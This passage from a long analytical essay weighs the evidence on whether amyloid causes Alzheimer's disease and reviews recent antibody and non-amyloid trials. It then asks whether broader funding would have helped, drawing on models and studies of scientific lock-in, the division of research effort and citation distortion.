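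The antibody trials gave mixed evidence for the link between amyloid and tau. Both drugs lowered a form of tau in the blood, but that form closely follows amyloid, so a drug that clears plaque could lower it without affecting tangles. In TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2, scans of tangles in the frontal lobe showed no significant difference between donanemab and placebo. In both that trial and CLARITY AD, treated patients' brains shrank slightly more than those of patients on placebo. Because the treated patients also declined more slowly, supporters attribute the extra shrinkage to the removal of plaque and the inflammation around it, but nobody has established the cause.

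The follow-up study of gantenerumab in inherited Alzheimer's disease, run by the Dominantly Inherited Alzheimer Network Trials Unit (DIAN-TU), comes closest to testing early removal of amyloid. The halving of risk among the 22 people who took the drug longest was statistically very uncertain, with a range from a reduction of nearly three-quarters to a slight increase. Among all 53 participants who began without symptoms and took any gantenerumab, the reduction was only about a fifth and could easily have been chance. The result is encouraging if one already has other reasons to expect it, but by itself it would persuade few people.

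The mutations, the protective variant and two positive randomised trials make it very likely that amyloid is a cause of Alzheimer's disease. Schneider-Joseph's claim that even a 30% slowing "proves" some causal role is slightly too strong, because the antibodies also raise the level of soluble Aβ42 in spinal fluid. In 2024 the neurologist Alberto Espay and colleagues argued that this increase, rather than the loss of plaque, might explain the benefit. On their theory, patients suffer from a shortage of normal amyloid-beta after it has clumped into plaques. But the inherited mutations are hard to explain that way, and even this theory makes amyloid part of the cause.

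### Plaques without dementia, and another failed antibody

It is harder to show that amyloid is the main cause. Schneider-Joseph makes two claims that together mean it is. The first is that removing the deposits about 15 years before symptoms began would have prevented almost all the tangles and dementia in people who now have Alzheimer's disease. The second is that severe enough deposits will cause dementia in almost anyone who lives long enough, typically after 15 to 20 years.

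On this view, healthy old people with plaques are not counterexamples. Someone whose plaques become severe at 75 would not be expected to develop dementia until 90 or later, and most people die before then. But those who die before then cannot confirm the theory either. Schneider-Joseph cites a better test, a study that followed healthy people for five years and found that every additional 10 centiloids of amyloid multiplied the chance of abnormal tau on a scan by 2.7. This relationship is strong, but a third factor, such as ageing immune cells, could still drive both amyloid and tau.

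He also accepts that infections may cause some cases by provoking the brain to make amyloid, as Robert Moir proposed. He counts these cases as support for the amyloid sequence, because amyloid would still come before tau. A virologist could describe the same patients as having a viral disease in which amyloid is an intermediate step. Both descriptions could be true, and they would suggest different treatments.

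The small benefit of the antibodies is consistent with two accounts. Amyloid may start a process that later continues without it, in which case removing it late would help only a little, however important it was at the start. It may instead be one of several causes acting at once, so that removing it alone has a small effect and removing it earlier might not help much more. Trials in people who already have symptoms cannot show which account is right.

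The most recent antibody to fail was sabirnetug, which Acumen Pharmaceuticals designed to bind oligomers. *Sabirnetug Misses Primary Endpoint in Phase 2 Alzheimer Disease Trial* (Walters, 2026) reports that 542 people with mild impairment or mild dementia received one of two doses or a placebo every four weeks. After 18 months, neither dose had slowed decline on the iADRS, and there was no meaningful difference on the CDR-SB. Plaque fell significantly in both treated groups, and about 10% of treated patients had brain swelling. Acumen announced the results on 30 October 2026 and stopped developing the drug.

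The trial was rather small for detecting a benefit the size of lecanemab's. It had about 180 people in each group (Acumen Pharmaceuticals, 2026). If patients' changes on the CDR-SB vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, which is typical of such trials, then with groups this size a difference must reach about 0.41 points to be statistically significant. A drug with the same true benefit as lecanemab, 0.45 points, would reach significance only about 57% of the time. CLARITY AD, with nearly 900 people in each group, needed a difference of only about 0.19 points. So the missed target alone would not have shown that sabirnetug was worse than lecanemab. The stronger evidence is that Acumen saw no meaningful benefit at either dose.

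Sabirnetug's failure counts mainly against the idea that oligomers are the form of amyloid to attack. Crenezumab, which also binds preferentially to oligomers, had already failed, and the two antibodies that work best are the ones that clear the most plaque. This pattern is awkward for researchers such as Ashe, who have long argued that plaque is a distraction. Sabirnetug's result is also a little awkward for regulators who accept plaque removal as a surrogate endpoint, because the drug reduced plaque and patients did no better. It is less awkward for them if the reduction was small, since sabirnetug would then belong with the other antibodies that cleared too little plaque.

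### Treatment before symptoms

If amyloid is the main cause, a drug that clears it years before symptoms should work far better than lecanemab or donanemab has so far. Several trials are now testing this with antibodies that, unlike the one used in A4, remove most of the plaque.

Lilly's TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 gives donanemab or a placebo to people with normal cognition whose blood tests indicate amyloid, and measures how long they take to develop clinical impairment. Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* described it as still under way in September 2026, and Schneider-Joseph expects results in 2027. Eisai's AHEAD 3-45 tests lecanemab over 216 weeks in two groups without symptoms, one with clearly raised amyloid and one with an intermediate level that might still be rising. Clinical Trials Arena noted in July 2026 that the makers of both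 drugs were still exploring their use before symptoms appear.

Roche is testing a newer antibody, trontinemab. Ordinary antibodies cross poorly from the blood into the brain. Trontinemab has an extra part that attaches to the transferrin receptor, which normally carries iron into the brain and carries the antibody across too. In an early trial, amyloid had fallen below 24 centiloids after 28 weeks in 49 of 54 patients on the higher dose (91%), according to Meglio, and fewer than 5% of those on the two main doses had brain swelling. If that rate holds, many more people could take the drug safely. But in the follow-up study there were small bleeds in eight patients and one case of swelling, and Clinical Trials Arena quotes analysts who doubt that the drug is as safe as it first looked.

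Trontinemab is a reworked version of gantenerumab, which failed in 2022. Roche blamed that failure on too little plaque removal. Trontinemab binds amyloid in the same way but removes much more of it, so its trials are an unusually clean test of Roche's explanation. Two of them, TRONTIER 1 and 2, have a planned total of about 1,600 patients with early symptoms, and Roche (2026) listed both as ongoing in July. If trontinemab clears the plaque but does no better than gantenerumab, it will be very hard to keep blaming such failures on too little plaque removal.

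A third trial, PrevenTRON, will give trontinemab or a placebo to about 1,600 people aged 55 to 80 who have normal cognition and a high level of the blood marker p-tau217. It was recruiting in Britain by October 2026. Dementia Community's *English NHS Trust opens UK recruitment for the PrevenTRON study* gives 2028 as the expected date for results, which seems early for a trial that has to wait for participants to become cognitively impaired.

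Trials like these will test Schneider-Joseph's 2025 forecast that an amyloid drug will slow decline by at least 75% by 2037. The result must come from a double-blind, placebo-controlled trial, on its preregistered main cognitive measure, with a p-value below 0.001. He says TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 might refute the forecast early if the drug keeps plaque very low and has a good safety record but still makes no substantial progress towards 75%.

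Few defenders of amyloid have committed themselves so clearly, and 75% is a demanding target, more than twice the best result so far. The conditions for early refutation are vaguer. "Substantial progress" could mean 50% or 40%, and a drug that causes brain swelling in a quarter of patients may not count as having a good safety record. Schneider-Joseph also expects the best results from combining early treatment, transport into the brain and binding like lecanemab's, and no current trial has all three. If treatment slows decline by 30% in TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3, he could blame the missing elements. A result that low would still count against the claim that amyloid is the main cause, because the participants will have had their plaque removed at the stage when, on his account, removal should matter most.

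## Would wider funding have produced a treatment sooner?

Daniel Alkon, the neuroscientist who could not interest drug companies in bryostatin, told Begley in 2019 that the field would be 10 or 15 years further ahead if amyloid had not dominated it. Paul Aisen, the leading amyloid proponent, denied that any years had been lost. Selkoe thought broader research would have helped but blamed small budgets for the lack of it.

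These are opinions, and nobody can rerun the past thirty years with a different budget to test them. If Alkon's estimate is right, patients could have had in 2019 the treatments they will now get between 2029 and 2034. Researchers have also begun to test the neglected ideas in randomised trials, and the results give some indication of what patients were missing.

### Antivirals and semaglutide

Ruth Itzhaki reported herpes simplex virus in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease in 1991. By 1995 doctors could prescribe valacyclovir, a pill that stops the virus from multiplying. Yet the first trial of the drug in Alzheimer's patients did not start recruiting until January 2018. Davangere Devanand, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, led the trial with money from NIH and the Alzheimer's Association, which had turned Itzhaki down in 2004.

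*Valacyclovir Treatment of Early Symptomatic Alzheimer Disease* (2026) reports a trial in which Devanand's team randomly assigned 120 people with early Alzheimer's symptoms and antibodies to herpes to take valacyclovir or a placebo for 78 weeks. On a 70-point cognitive test where a higher score is worse, scores rose by 10.9 points on the drug and 6.9 on placebo. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.0 to 6.8 points, all in favour of the placebo. Scans showed no clear difference in amyloid or tau.

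More than a fifth of the participants dropped out, and the groups did not differ significantly in daily function, so the apparent harm could be due to chance. A worthwhile benefit is much harder to reconcile with these results. According to Scimex's *Cold sore drug shows no benefit for early Alzheimer's disease*, an editorial published with the trial concluded that it is now reasonable to assume reactivated herpes simplex type 1 does not contribute to symptoms, which is a strong conclusion to draw from 120 people. Devanand was more cautious in Columbia University's *Antiviral Treatment Fails to Slow Early-Stage Alzheimer’s*. He advised against using antivirals to treat early Alzheimer's, but pointed out that no controlled trial had tested whether long-term treatment after infection could prevent the disease.

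The earlier evidence had looked very strong. *Herpes simplex virus infection and Alzheimer's disease* describes a study of insurance records in Taiwan in which people over 50 with newly diagnosed herpes were 2.6 times as likely as others to develop dementia. Among those with herpes, people who took antivirals had a 91% lower risk than those who did not. Hardly any drug prevents a chronic disease that well, so the size of the effect was itself a reason for suspicion. People who get a prescription may differ from people who don't in health, income or how often they see a doctor. The records also lacked ApoE4 status and blood tests for herpes, and most of the dementia in them was not Alzheimer's disease.

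Much the same happened with semaglutide, the diabetes and weight-loss drug sold as Ozempic and Wegovy. In health records, people taking drugs of this type had less dementia, and researchers thought the drugs might reduce inflammation in the brain. Novo Nordisk, the manufacturer, ran two Phase 3 trials, EVOKE and EVOKE+, in 3,808 people with confirmed amyloid and early symptoms. Patients took semaglutide or a placebo as a daily pill. The main measure was the CDR-SB after two years.

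*Efficacy and safety of oral semaglutide 14 mg flexible dose* (2026) reports that patients on semaglutide worsened 0.08 points less than the placebo group in EVOKE and 0.10 points more in EVOKE+. The largest benefits within the 95% confidence intervals were 0.35 and 0.17 points, so even a benefit the size of lecanemab's (0.45 points) is unlikely. Novo Nordisk also compared patients by sex, age, race, weight and diabetes, and found no group that benefited. This is a very clear negative result, at least for this dose in people who already have symptoms.

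### Drugs for inflammation

Researchers ran a large prevention trial of at least one rival idea, that inflammation drives Alzheimer's disease, while the amyloid hypothesis was dominant and long before the recent trials. In 2001 a team with NIH funding began giving naproxen, celecoxib or a placebo to about 2,500 older people without dementia who had a family history of it. Records of people who took such painkillers had suggested that the drugs were protective. The team stopped the drugs in 2004 over fears of heart attacks and strokes, and found no sign that they had prevented dementia.

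The newer drugs are more precise. AL002, an antibody from Alector and AbbVie, activates TREM2, a protein on the brain's immune cells. Geneticists had found around 2012 that certain rare variants of the TREM2 gene greatly raise the risk of Alzheimer's disease. That is a better reason to choose a target than a pattern in insurance records. A Phase 2 trial gave 381 people with early disease one of three doses or a placebo. Being Patient's *Alzheimer's Clinical Trials* (2026) reports that AL002 did not slow decline and made ARIA more frequent. Guth counts it among several new drugs that failed even though they were shown to act on their targets. AL002 was therefore a fairer test of whether activating TREM2 helps patients than tarenflurbil was of the amyloid hypothesis.

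Raymond Tesi founded INmune Bio, which makes XPro1595, after investors turned him away. The drug neutralises TNF, a protein that promotes inflammation. In a Phase 2 trial of about 200 people, it did not slow cognitive decline. The company now hopes it helps people with both plaques and high levels of inflammation, and is planning a larger trial in them. These may be the right patients, but the makers of bapineuzumab and solanezumab also found promising groups of patients in failed trials, and their next trials were disappointing. The XPro1595 trial also lasted only about six months. Many patients on placebo hardly decline in that time, so any benefit from a drug would be hard to detect.

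AR1001 relaxes blood vessels to increase blood flow to the brain. Results from a Phase 3 trial of the drug came out in November 2026. Among all 1,535 patients, the result favoured the drug but was not statistically significant. Pharmaphorum reports that AriBio, the drug's maker, highlighted a 31% slowing among patients who were taking no other Alzheimer's drug.

### Diranersen

The most encouraging result outside amyloid comes from diranersen, an antisense oligonucleotide that lowers tau. This short synthetic strand attaches to the RNA from which cells make tau, so they make less of it. Doctors inject it into the fluid around the spinal cord. Earlier tau drugs were mostly antibodies, which mainly reach tau outside cells, and two of these, gosuranemab and tilavonemab, failed in 2021. Diranersen also reduces tau inside cells, where the tangles form.

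Biogen tested the anti-tau drug diranersen in CELIA, a Phase 2 trial with 416 participants with early Alzheimer's disease. *Anti-Tau Agent Diranersen Slows Cognitive Decline Across Multiple Endpoints* (Meglio, 2026) compares the results after 76 weeks with those of 115 patients on placebo.

| Dose of diranersen | Patients | Slowing of decline on the CDR-SB | Slowing on a cognitive test (ADAS-Cog13) |
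|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mg every 24 weeks | 60 | 26% | 42% |
| 115 mg every 24 weeks | 115 | 14% | 32% |
| 115 mg every 12 weeks | 116 | 9% | 29% |

Total tau in spinal fluid fell by 50% to 65%, and scans showed fewer tangles in every brain region the researchers examined, a combination no earlier drug had achieved.

However, CELIA missed its primary endpoint. Biogen had designed the trial to show that higher doses slow decline more, but on the CDR-SB the order was reversed, and the lowest dose did best. The investigators interpreted this as a sign of an optimal dose. They may be right, because neurons need some tau and the highest dose caused more serious side effects. But the result could also be due to chance, because the low-dose group was the smallest and so had the least reliable average.

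Patients on the low dose declined 0.54 points less on the CDR-SB than those on placebo. That is short of the roughly 0.62 points needed for statistical significance when comparing 60 patients with 115, assuming the usual standard deviation of 2 points. The average slowing across all three doses, weighted by number of patients, was about 14%, or 0.3 points. The results on the cognitive test were stronger and more consistent, and were statistically significant for all three doses, though without correction for the number of comparisons. On a separate measure of daily function, no dose did better than placebo.

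In November 2026 Biogen announced that by 96 weeks the advantage of the low dose had grown to 38%, or 1.09 points. That would be more than twice lecanemab's effect, but the placebo-controlled part of the trial had ended at 76 weeks. In *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026), the neurologist Hanul Bhandari explains that the later figure comes from an open-label extension, in which everyone could receive diranersen and knew it. The comparison group was the patients who had started on placebo, and by then they had received one dose of the drug or none.

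If diranersen works quickly, that one dose would make the gap look smaller than it is. Other features of the comparison could make it look bigger. About 87% of the low-dose group completed the first part, and 94% of all those who completed it continued, leaving only about 50 people on the low dose. Biogen's percentages also imply that the comparison group worsened by about 2.1 points in the first 76 weeks and by another 0.8 in the next 20, so its rate of decline rose by nearly half. Some of the extra benefit therefore comes from this faster decline, and the treated patients may or may not have declined the same way without the drug. A Phase 3 trial, due to start in 2027, should settle the matter.

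Even if diranersen succeeds, it will only partly support Alkon's view. Tau is one of the two proteins that have defined the disease since Alois Alzheimer's time, and a tau drug that works would fit the sequence from amyloid to tau to dying neurons. More money for tau research in the 1990s might have produced such a drug sooner. But the delay was mostly due to the technology. Regulators did not approve the first antisense drug for injection into the spinal fluid until 2016, for a muscle-wasting disease in children, and the first trial of diranersen began the following year.

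### Shingles vaccination and lithium

The best evidence that viruses play a role now comes from a shingles vaccine. In April 2025 the Stanford epidemiologist Pascal Geldsetzer and his colleagues published a natural experiment in *Nature*. In this kind of study, a policy happens to divide people roughly as random assignment would in a trial. Wales introduced the vaccine in September 2013, and only people born on or after 2 September 1933 were ever eligible. People born a week before that date hardly differ from those born a week after, but almost nobody in the older group had the vaccine, compared with nearly half of those just young enough to qualify.

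Over the next seven years, the slightly younger group received fewer dementia diagnoses. The researchers calculated that vaccination lowered a person's chance of a diagnosis by 3.5 percentage points, or about a fifth. This is much stronger evidence than the Taiwanese records, because eligibility depended on people's birth dates rather than their health or habits. A similar cut-off in Australia gave a similar result.

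The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 7.1 percentage points, so the true effect could be very small. The diagnoses came from health records and covered all dementia, not only Alzheimer's disease. The effect was also much clearer in women than in men. Shingles comes from the chickenpox virus, a relative of the one Itzhaki studied. The vaccine might work by preventing the chickenpox virus from reactivating, or by stimulating the immune system more generally. If it works at all, it is a cheap and fairly safe way to prevent some dementia, unlike any of the drugs in this section.

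Researchers had a chance to look for this effect much earlier. Between 1998 and 2001, a large American shingles trial randomly gave about 38,500 people aged 60 or over either a vaccine of the same type or a placebo, but it did not measure dementia. The result might have been unclear anyway, because follow-up averaged only about three years and the placebo group was later offered the vaccine. But if the field had taken viruses more seriously, researchers would at least have had a reason to check for an effect on dementia.

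The evidence on lithium is at an earlier stage. Bruce Yankner of Harvard, who had worked with Rachael Neve on the 1989 APP stub experiment, published it with his colleagues in *Nature* in August 2025. They measured 27 metals in brain tissue from people who had died with and without memory problems. Lithium, which the brain contains naturally in tiny amounts, was the only one significantly lower in people with mild cognitive impairment. Plaques seemed to trap it. Mice fed a diet that halved the lithium in their brains developed more plaques and more abnormal tau, and their memory got worse. Lithium orotate, a form that plaques trap less readily, prevented this damage and restored memory in the mice.

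This evidence combines a correlation in human tissue with an experiment in animals, and many treatments that restored memory in mice have then done nothing for patients. A 2026 pilot trial of low-dose lithium in people with mild cognitive impairment found no slowing of decline, according to Being Patient. Further trials will test other doses and forms of lithium in people whose impairment is due to Alzheimer's disease. The theory also conflicts less with the amyloid hypothesis than it may seem to, because plaques take the lithium away.

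Lithium and valacyclovir are old drugs that any manufacturer can make, so no company stands to earn much by proving that either works against Alzheimer's disease. Research on such drugs depends more on public or charitable money than research on a new antibody does. If grant panels did neglect this research, companies were unlikely to fund it instead.

### Does failure now mean failure then?

These trials are too few to show that earlier funding would have been wasted. The antiviral idea has had one completed trial of valacyclovir, with 120 people, and TREM2 activation and XPro1595 have each had one mid-sized trial. Amyloid drugs failed for two decades before lecanemab succeeded, and lecanemab would probably not exist if everyone had judged the amyloid idea by its first few drugs.

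Amyloid researchers also learned to run better trials during those two decades. They developed a scan that showed whether a patient had plaques and whether a drug had removed them, and they learned from bapineuzumab how much removal was too little. Devanand had no comparable scan to show whether herpes was active in a participant's brain, or whether valacyclovir had suppressed it there. Such tools take years of laboratory work, and the laboratories that might have developed them for viruses often couldn't get grants.

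Nearly all the recent trials treated people who already had symptoms. Guth cites research on families with inherited Alzheimer's disease that found the first detectable changes 15 to 25 years before symptoms. An infection could in principle set off the disease at 55 and no longer affect it by 71, the average age of patients in Devanand's trial. Defenders of amyloid have likewise argued that their own treatments failed because they were given too late, and anyone who accepts that argument for amyloid should accept it for viruses. In both cases, the people making the argument should run the earlier trial and accept its result.

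Still, the failures weaken the more dramatic claim that the amyloid camp kept a cure from patients. For that to be true, someone must have had a treatment that works. Bryostatin, valacyclovir, semaglutide, AL002, XPro1595 and simufilam have now each been through a randomised trial, and none slowed the disease. Novo Nordisk had ample money and tested semaglutide in more people than were in the main trials of lecanemab and donanemab combined. Itzhaki's reviewers were at least right that the existing evidence on herpes could mislead.

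Guth writes that the failure to find a treatment "was not primarily scientific. It was institutional", yet nearly all the non-amyloid trials he counted failed as well. He attributes these failures to companies defining the disease wrongly and treating it too late, whatever the target. If he is right, a company that switched from amyloid to inflammation in 2012 would most likely have failed too.

How much time was lost also depends on when each test first became possible. Nobody could have developed AL002 before geneticists linked TREM2 to the disease, and US regulators first approved semaglutide only in December 2017, less than four years before its Alzheimer's trials began. For antivirals the gap was 23 years, from 1995 to 2018. Much of that delay was avoidable, since the drug existed and a trial of 120 people is small. If someone had run it in 1998, it would probably have shown that the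 drug doesn't help patients with symptoms, leaving twenty years to try prevention.

### What a fifth of the budget could buy

A calculation shows when spreading money more widely makes success more likely. Suppose a budget pays for ten drug programmes based on a favoured idea, which has a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, each drug has a 20% chance of working, and if it is wrong, none can work. The chance of at least one success is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or 44.6%.

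Cutting the funding by a fifth leaves eight programmes, whose chance of at least one success is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8⁸), or 41.6%. The last two programmes together added only 3 percentage points, because eight attempts will probably find a drug that works if the idea is right, and two more would not help if it is wrong.

Suppose the money saved pays for four long shots at half the price each. Each is based on a different idea, has a 2% chance of success, and succeeds or fails independently. The chance that everything fails is then (1 − 0.416) × 0.98⁴, or 53.9%, so the chance of at least one success is 46.1%. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

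| Favoured drugs | Chance for each long shot | All money on the favourite | A fifth moved to four long shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| All depend on one idea | 5% | 44.6% | 52.4% |
| All depend on one idea | 2% | 44.6% | 46.1% |
| All depend on one idea | 0.4% | 44.6% | 42.5% |
| Independent, 5% chance each | 2% | 40.1% | 38.8% |

When all the favoured drugs depend on one idea, moving the money to long shots helps if each has a better than 1.3% chance of success, which is well below the 10% overall chance of each favoured drug. In the last row, the favoured drugs succeed or fail independently, so the ninth and tenth are worth nearly as much as the first. A long shot at half the price then needs a chance of at least 2.5%.

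Past success rates fall on both sides of 1.3%. Guth cites an analysis of 244 Alzheimer's compounds tested between 2002 and 2012, of which regulators approved one (0.4%), and a later count of two successes against 98 failures (2%). Both figures are generous, because the one approved compound, memantine, only eases symptoms, and the two later successes are aducanumab, which Biogen has abandoned, and oligomannate, a seaweed-derived drug approved in China. A typical long shot may therefore not have been worth a full-scale trial. Even at 2%, the gain in the table is only 1.5 percentage points, which is too small to support an estimate of 10 to 15 lost years.

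Long shots are much easier to justify if the first test is cheap. Devanand's trial had about a fifteenth as many participants as the main lecanemab trial. If a long shot costs a tenth as much as a favoured programme, a fifth of the budget pays for twenty long shots, and each needs only a 0.27% chance of success to be worth trying. The true threshold is somewhat higher, because a small trial can miss a modest benefit and a promising result would need a larger trial to confirm it. But most of the researchers whom grant panels turned down were asking for about the cost of a small trial, or less.

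The calculation also assumes that the drugs do not all share some other flaw. If there is a 50% chance that no drug can do much once symptoms have begun, every percentage in the last two columns halves, however the money is divided among targets. Funders can guard against this by spending some of the money on trials in people who are still well. These trials need more participants and take longer, which makes them a poor fit for a five-year grant or a patent close to expiry.

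## What do models and data on science say about lock-in and its remedies?

The calculation about moving a fifth of the budget assumed that one funder divides all the money, but in fact thousands of scientists, reviewers and companies make their own choices. Each choice depends partly on what others have already done. Economists and philosophers have built simple models of how these choices combine, and other researchers have looked for the patterns from these models in data on real grants and papers.

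### How an early lead can decide the outcome

The economist Brian Arthur studied increasing returns, in which an option becomes more attractive as more people choose it. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) gives the example of an island where cars arrive all at once and people may drive on either side of the road. At first they use both sides, but once enough more drivers happen to use one side, the rest have a good reason to switch to it.

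*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* explains his main model, in which two equally common kinds of customer arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Suppose half the customers value A at 10 points and B at 6.5, the other half the reverse, and each earlier buyer adds 1 point to a technology's value. Customers follow their own taste as long as neither technology leads by 4 buyers. But once A is 4 buyers ahead, even customers who naturally prefer B do better with A (6.5 + 4 = 10.5, against 10). From then on everyone buys A, and its lead keeps growing.

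With no head start, each technology has a 50% chance of winning, and the outcome is settled after 16 buyers on average. If A starts with a lead of 2 buyers, its chance rises to 75%. The winner need not be the better technology. If A wins, nobody will find out whether B would have improved faster with use. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) concludes that ordinary taxes and subsidies cannot easily undo such an outcome. If A is 10 buyers ahead, a subsidy of 5 points for B changes no buyer's choice. A subsidy of 14 points leads every buyer to choose B and, if it continues, B takes the market.

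Arthur's best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, which survived although a rival layout was reportedly much faster. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis later argued that the evidence for the rival was poor, so even this example of an inferior technology winning is disputed.

Amyloid research had increasing returns of this kind, since each programme made the next one cheaper. But amyloid owed its early lead to evidence from inherited mutations, not to luck as in Arthur's model. Lock-in in that model is also complete, whereas amyloid's share of the drugs in trials fell from a third to 18% in about a decade. The model fits the largest trials of the 2010s better, because those were where a company saved the most money by reusing what it already had.

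### Why a community should back the weaker theory too

A scientist who wants to find the truth will usually work on the theory with the best evidence. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) pointed out that if everyone does this, the community may do badly. He gives the example of a group of chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule and can either use X-rays or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more promising, so everyone uses them, and if that method fails, nobody finds the answer.

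In one version of the model, the chance that a method works with *n* people on it is *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)). Here *p* is the chance of success with unlimited effort, and *k* measures how quickly the chance rises toward *p* as people are added. Each new person raises the chance by less than the one before. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumed that at most one method will succeed. If there are *N* scientists, the best number to put on the stronger method is (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / (2*k*), where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the values of *p* for the stronger and weaker methods.

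Suppose there are 20 chemists and *k* is 0.2. With unlimited effort, X-rays would have a 60% chance of success and model building would have a 30% chance. The formula gives 11.7, so 12 chemists should use X-rays and 8 should build models.

| Chemists on X-rays / models | Chance that X-rays succeed | Chance that models succeed | Chance of an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 0 | 58.9% | 0% | 58.9% |
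| 15 / 5 | 57.0% | 19.0% | 76.0% |
| 12 / 8 | 54.6% | 23.9% | 78.5% |

Moving eight people costs the stronger method only 4.3 percentage points, because it was already crowded.

The middle row shows what happens if the chemists care only about winning a prize. Kitcher assumed that if a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize. Some chemists will then prefer the weaker method, because they would compete with fewer people for the prize. With these numbers they settle at 15 and 5, where nobody gains by switching. The community still gets most of the benefit of the best split. Kitcher concluded that ambition, stubbornness and personal loyalty can be useful to science.

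In this version of the model, dividing the work helps only if *kN* is greater than ln(*p*₁/*p*₂), which is 0.69 here. If the methods responded ten times more slowly to extra people, *kN* would be 0.4, and all 20 chemists should use X-rays. This lends some support to Selkoe's view that small NIH budgets were to blame for the neglect of other ideas, since a small field may have to concentrate on one approach. But by the same reasoning, the case for concentration weakened as NIH's dementia budget grew sixfold between 2015 and 2024.

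Unlike Kitcher's chemists, Alzheimer's researchers could not switch approaches whenever they liked. A neuroscientist in 2000 could see that proving a neglected theory would bring more glory than publishing another amyloid paper, but trying to prove it required a grant from a panel on which many people favoured amyloid.

A large community of prize-seekers can also get stuck on one method if the alternative needs a critical mass of people to make progress, because no single scientist gains by switching to it alone. Kitcher's answer was the laboratory director, who can move a whole group at once. A funder could do the same by paying for a centre on viruses and dementia instead of one small grant, which might fail simply because it was small.

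### Can scientists share too much?

Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, used computer simulations to study a different way that scientists can lose a good idea. The simulated scientists choose between two options, such as an old treatment that works half the time and a new one that works slightly more often, though none of them knows yet that it is better. In each round, every scientist uses the treatment that currently looks better to them, then revises that opinion based on their own results and those of colleagues they are in touch with. If everyone gives up on the new treatment, they get no further results on it that could change their minds.

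Sharing results can lead all the scientists in a field to drop a better treatment, as a simplified case shows. Suppose the new treatment works 55% of the time, and ten scientists each try it on ten patients and drop it if it does worse than 50%. If they pool their results, there is about a 13% chance that fewer than 50 of the 100 patients recover and all ten scientists abandon the treatment. If they keep their results to themselves, each has a 26% chance of dropping it, but the chance that all ten do is less than one in 500,000. Someone will almost certainly carry on testing, and later results can bring the others back.

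When scientists work in isolation, about a quarter of them keep using the worse treatment, even though they could have learned from their colleagues' data that the other was better. Zollman found throughout the simulations that communities that shared less were more reliable but slower.

The effect is also fragile. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *Is Less Really More?*, reran the model with other settings and found that limiting communication helps only when there are few scientists, each has little data, and the two options are almost equally good. Likewise, in the simplified case, if each of the ten scientists treats 100 patients instead of ten, the chance that the pooled results mislead them falls from 13% to less than 0.1%. So the model is a poor argument for telling scientists to stop sharing data. Many models of this type do support the more general point that a community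 does better if it keeps pursuing several options for a while.

In Zollman's model, scientists drop an option because of bad luck in early tests. That could easily happen to antivirals after one trial of 120 people, and it might have happened to amyloid in 2012 if its supporters had been less stubborn. But it does not describe what happened to rival theories in the 1990s, because researchers mostly never had the money to test them.

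### What happens when a leading scientist dies

The influence of powerful scientists is difficult to measure because they tend to work in fields that are important anyway. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) addressed this problem in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* by studying 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still active in research. They used software that groups papers by topic to map 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked, and compared them with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists had lived.

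After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison group. People who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Most of them had done little or no work in the subfield before. Their papers drew on different and more recent research, and were unusually likely to become influential. The number of papers among the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number of little-cited papers did not rise.

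Only three of the 452 stars had sat on an NIH study section in the five years before they died, and only three had edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars had rarely blocked outsiders directly, and that outsiders had mostly stayed away because they did not want to challenge a dominant figure. The stars' collaborators may have been a bigger obstacle. Among the most eminent stars, outsiders' papers increased by 14% after the star's death where relatively few collaborators had served on NIH panels, and did not increase where more had. The group with more panel members was small, so this difference is uncertain.

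This fits Khachaturian's and Tansey's accounts of Alzheimer's research fairly well. But the study does not show that science as a whole gained from the deaths. The newcomers' total output stayed the same, so their new papers replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues call the overall effect on welfare ambiguous.

### Large fields and selective citation

Size alone may make a field harder to change. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They ranked the 50 most-cited papers in each subject every year and measured how closely each ranking matched the next year's. On a scale where 1 means no change, the match was 0.25 in a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one that publishes 100,000.

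In the largest fields, the top papers attract as many citations each year as the year before, while citations to most other papers decline. Chu and Evans suggest that researchers who face too many new papers fall back on the famous ones, and that new ideas appear so quickly that none gets enough attention to spread. They treat a paper as disruptive if later papers cite it instead of the work it built on. By this measure, 49% of papers were disruptive in the smaller fields and 13% in the largest.

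Fields usually grow as they age, so age could explain some of this. *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* considers the possibility that young fields try various approaches until they find a fruitful one, which then attracts more people. In that case, a stable list of classics would be a sign of success. Chu and Evans found that size still mattered after they allowed for time, but they could not rule out other causes. Their results suggest that giving a field more money and scientists will not automatically make it more open, though the extra money may support more ideas.

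Inclusion body myositis is a disease that wastes the muscles of older people. Many papers stated as fact that amyloid-beta builds up in the muscle fibres and injures them. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, by the neurologist Steven Greenberg (2009), traces this claim through 242 papers and 675 citations to find out what it was based on.

Ten of the papers contained early experimental data on the question. Four, all from the same laboratory, supported the claim, and six weakened or contradicted it. Yet 94% of the citations to these ten papers went to the four supportive ones. Review articles, which contained no new data, then repeated the claim, and some papers cited a hypothesis as if it were a finding. Greenberg also obtained NIH grant applications under freedom of information law and found the same distortions in them, sometimes used to justify funding.

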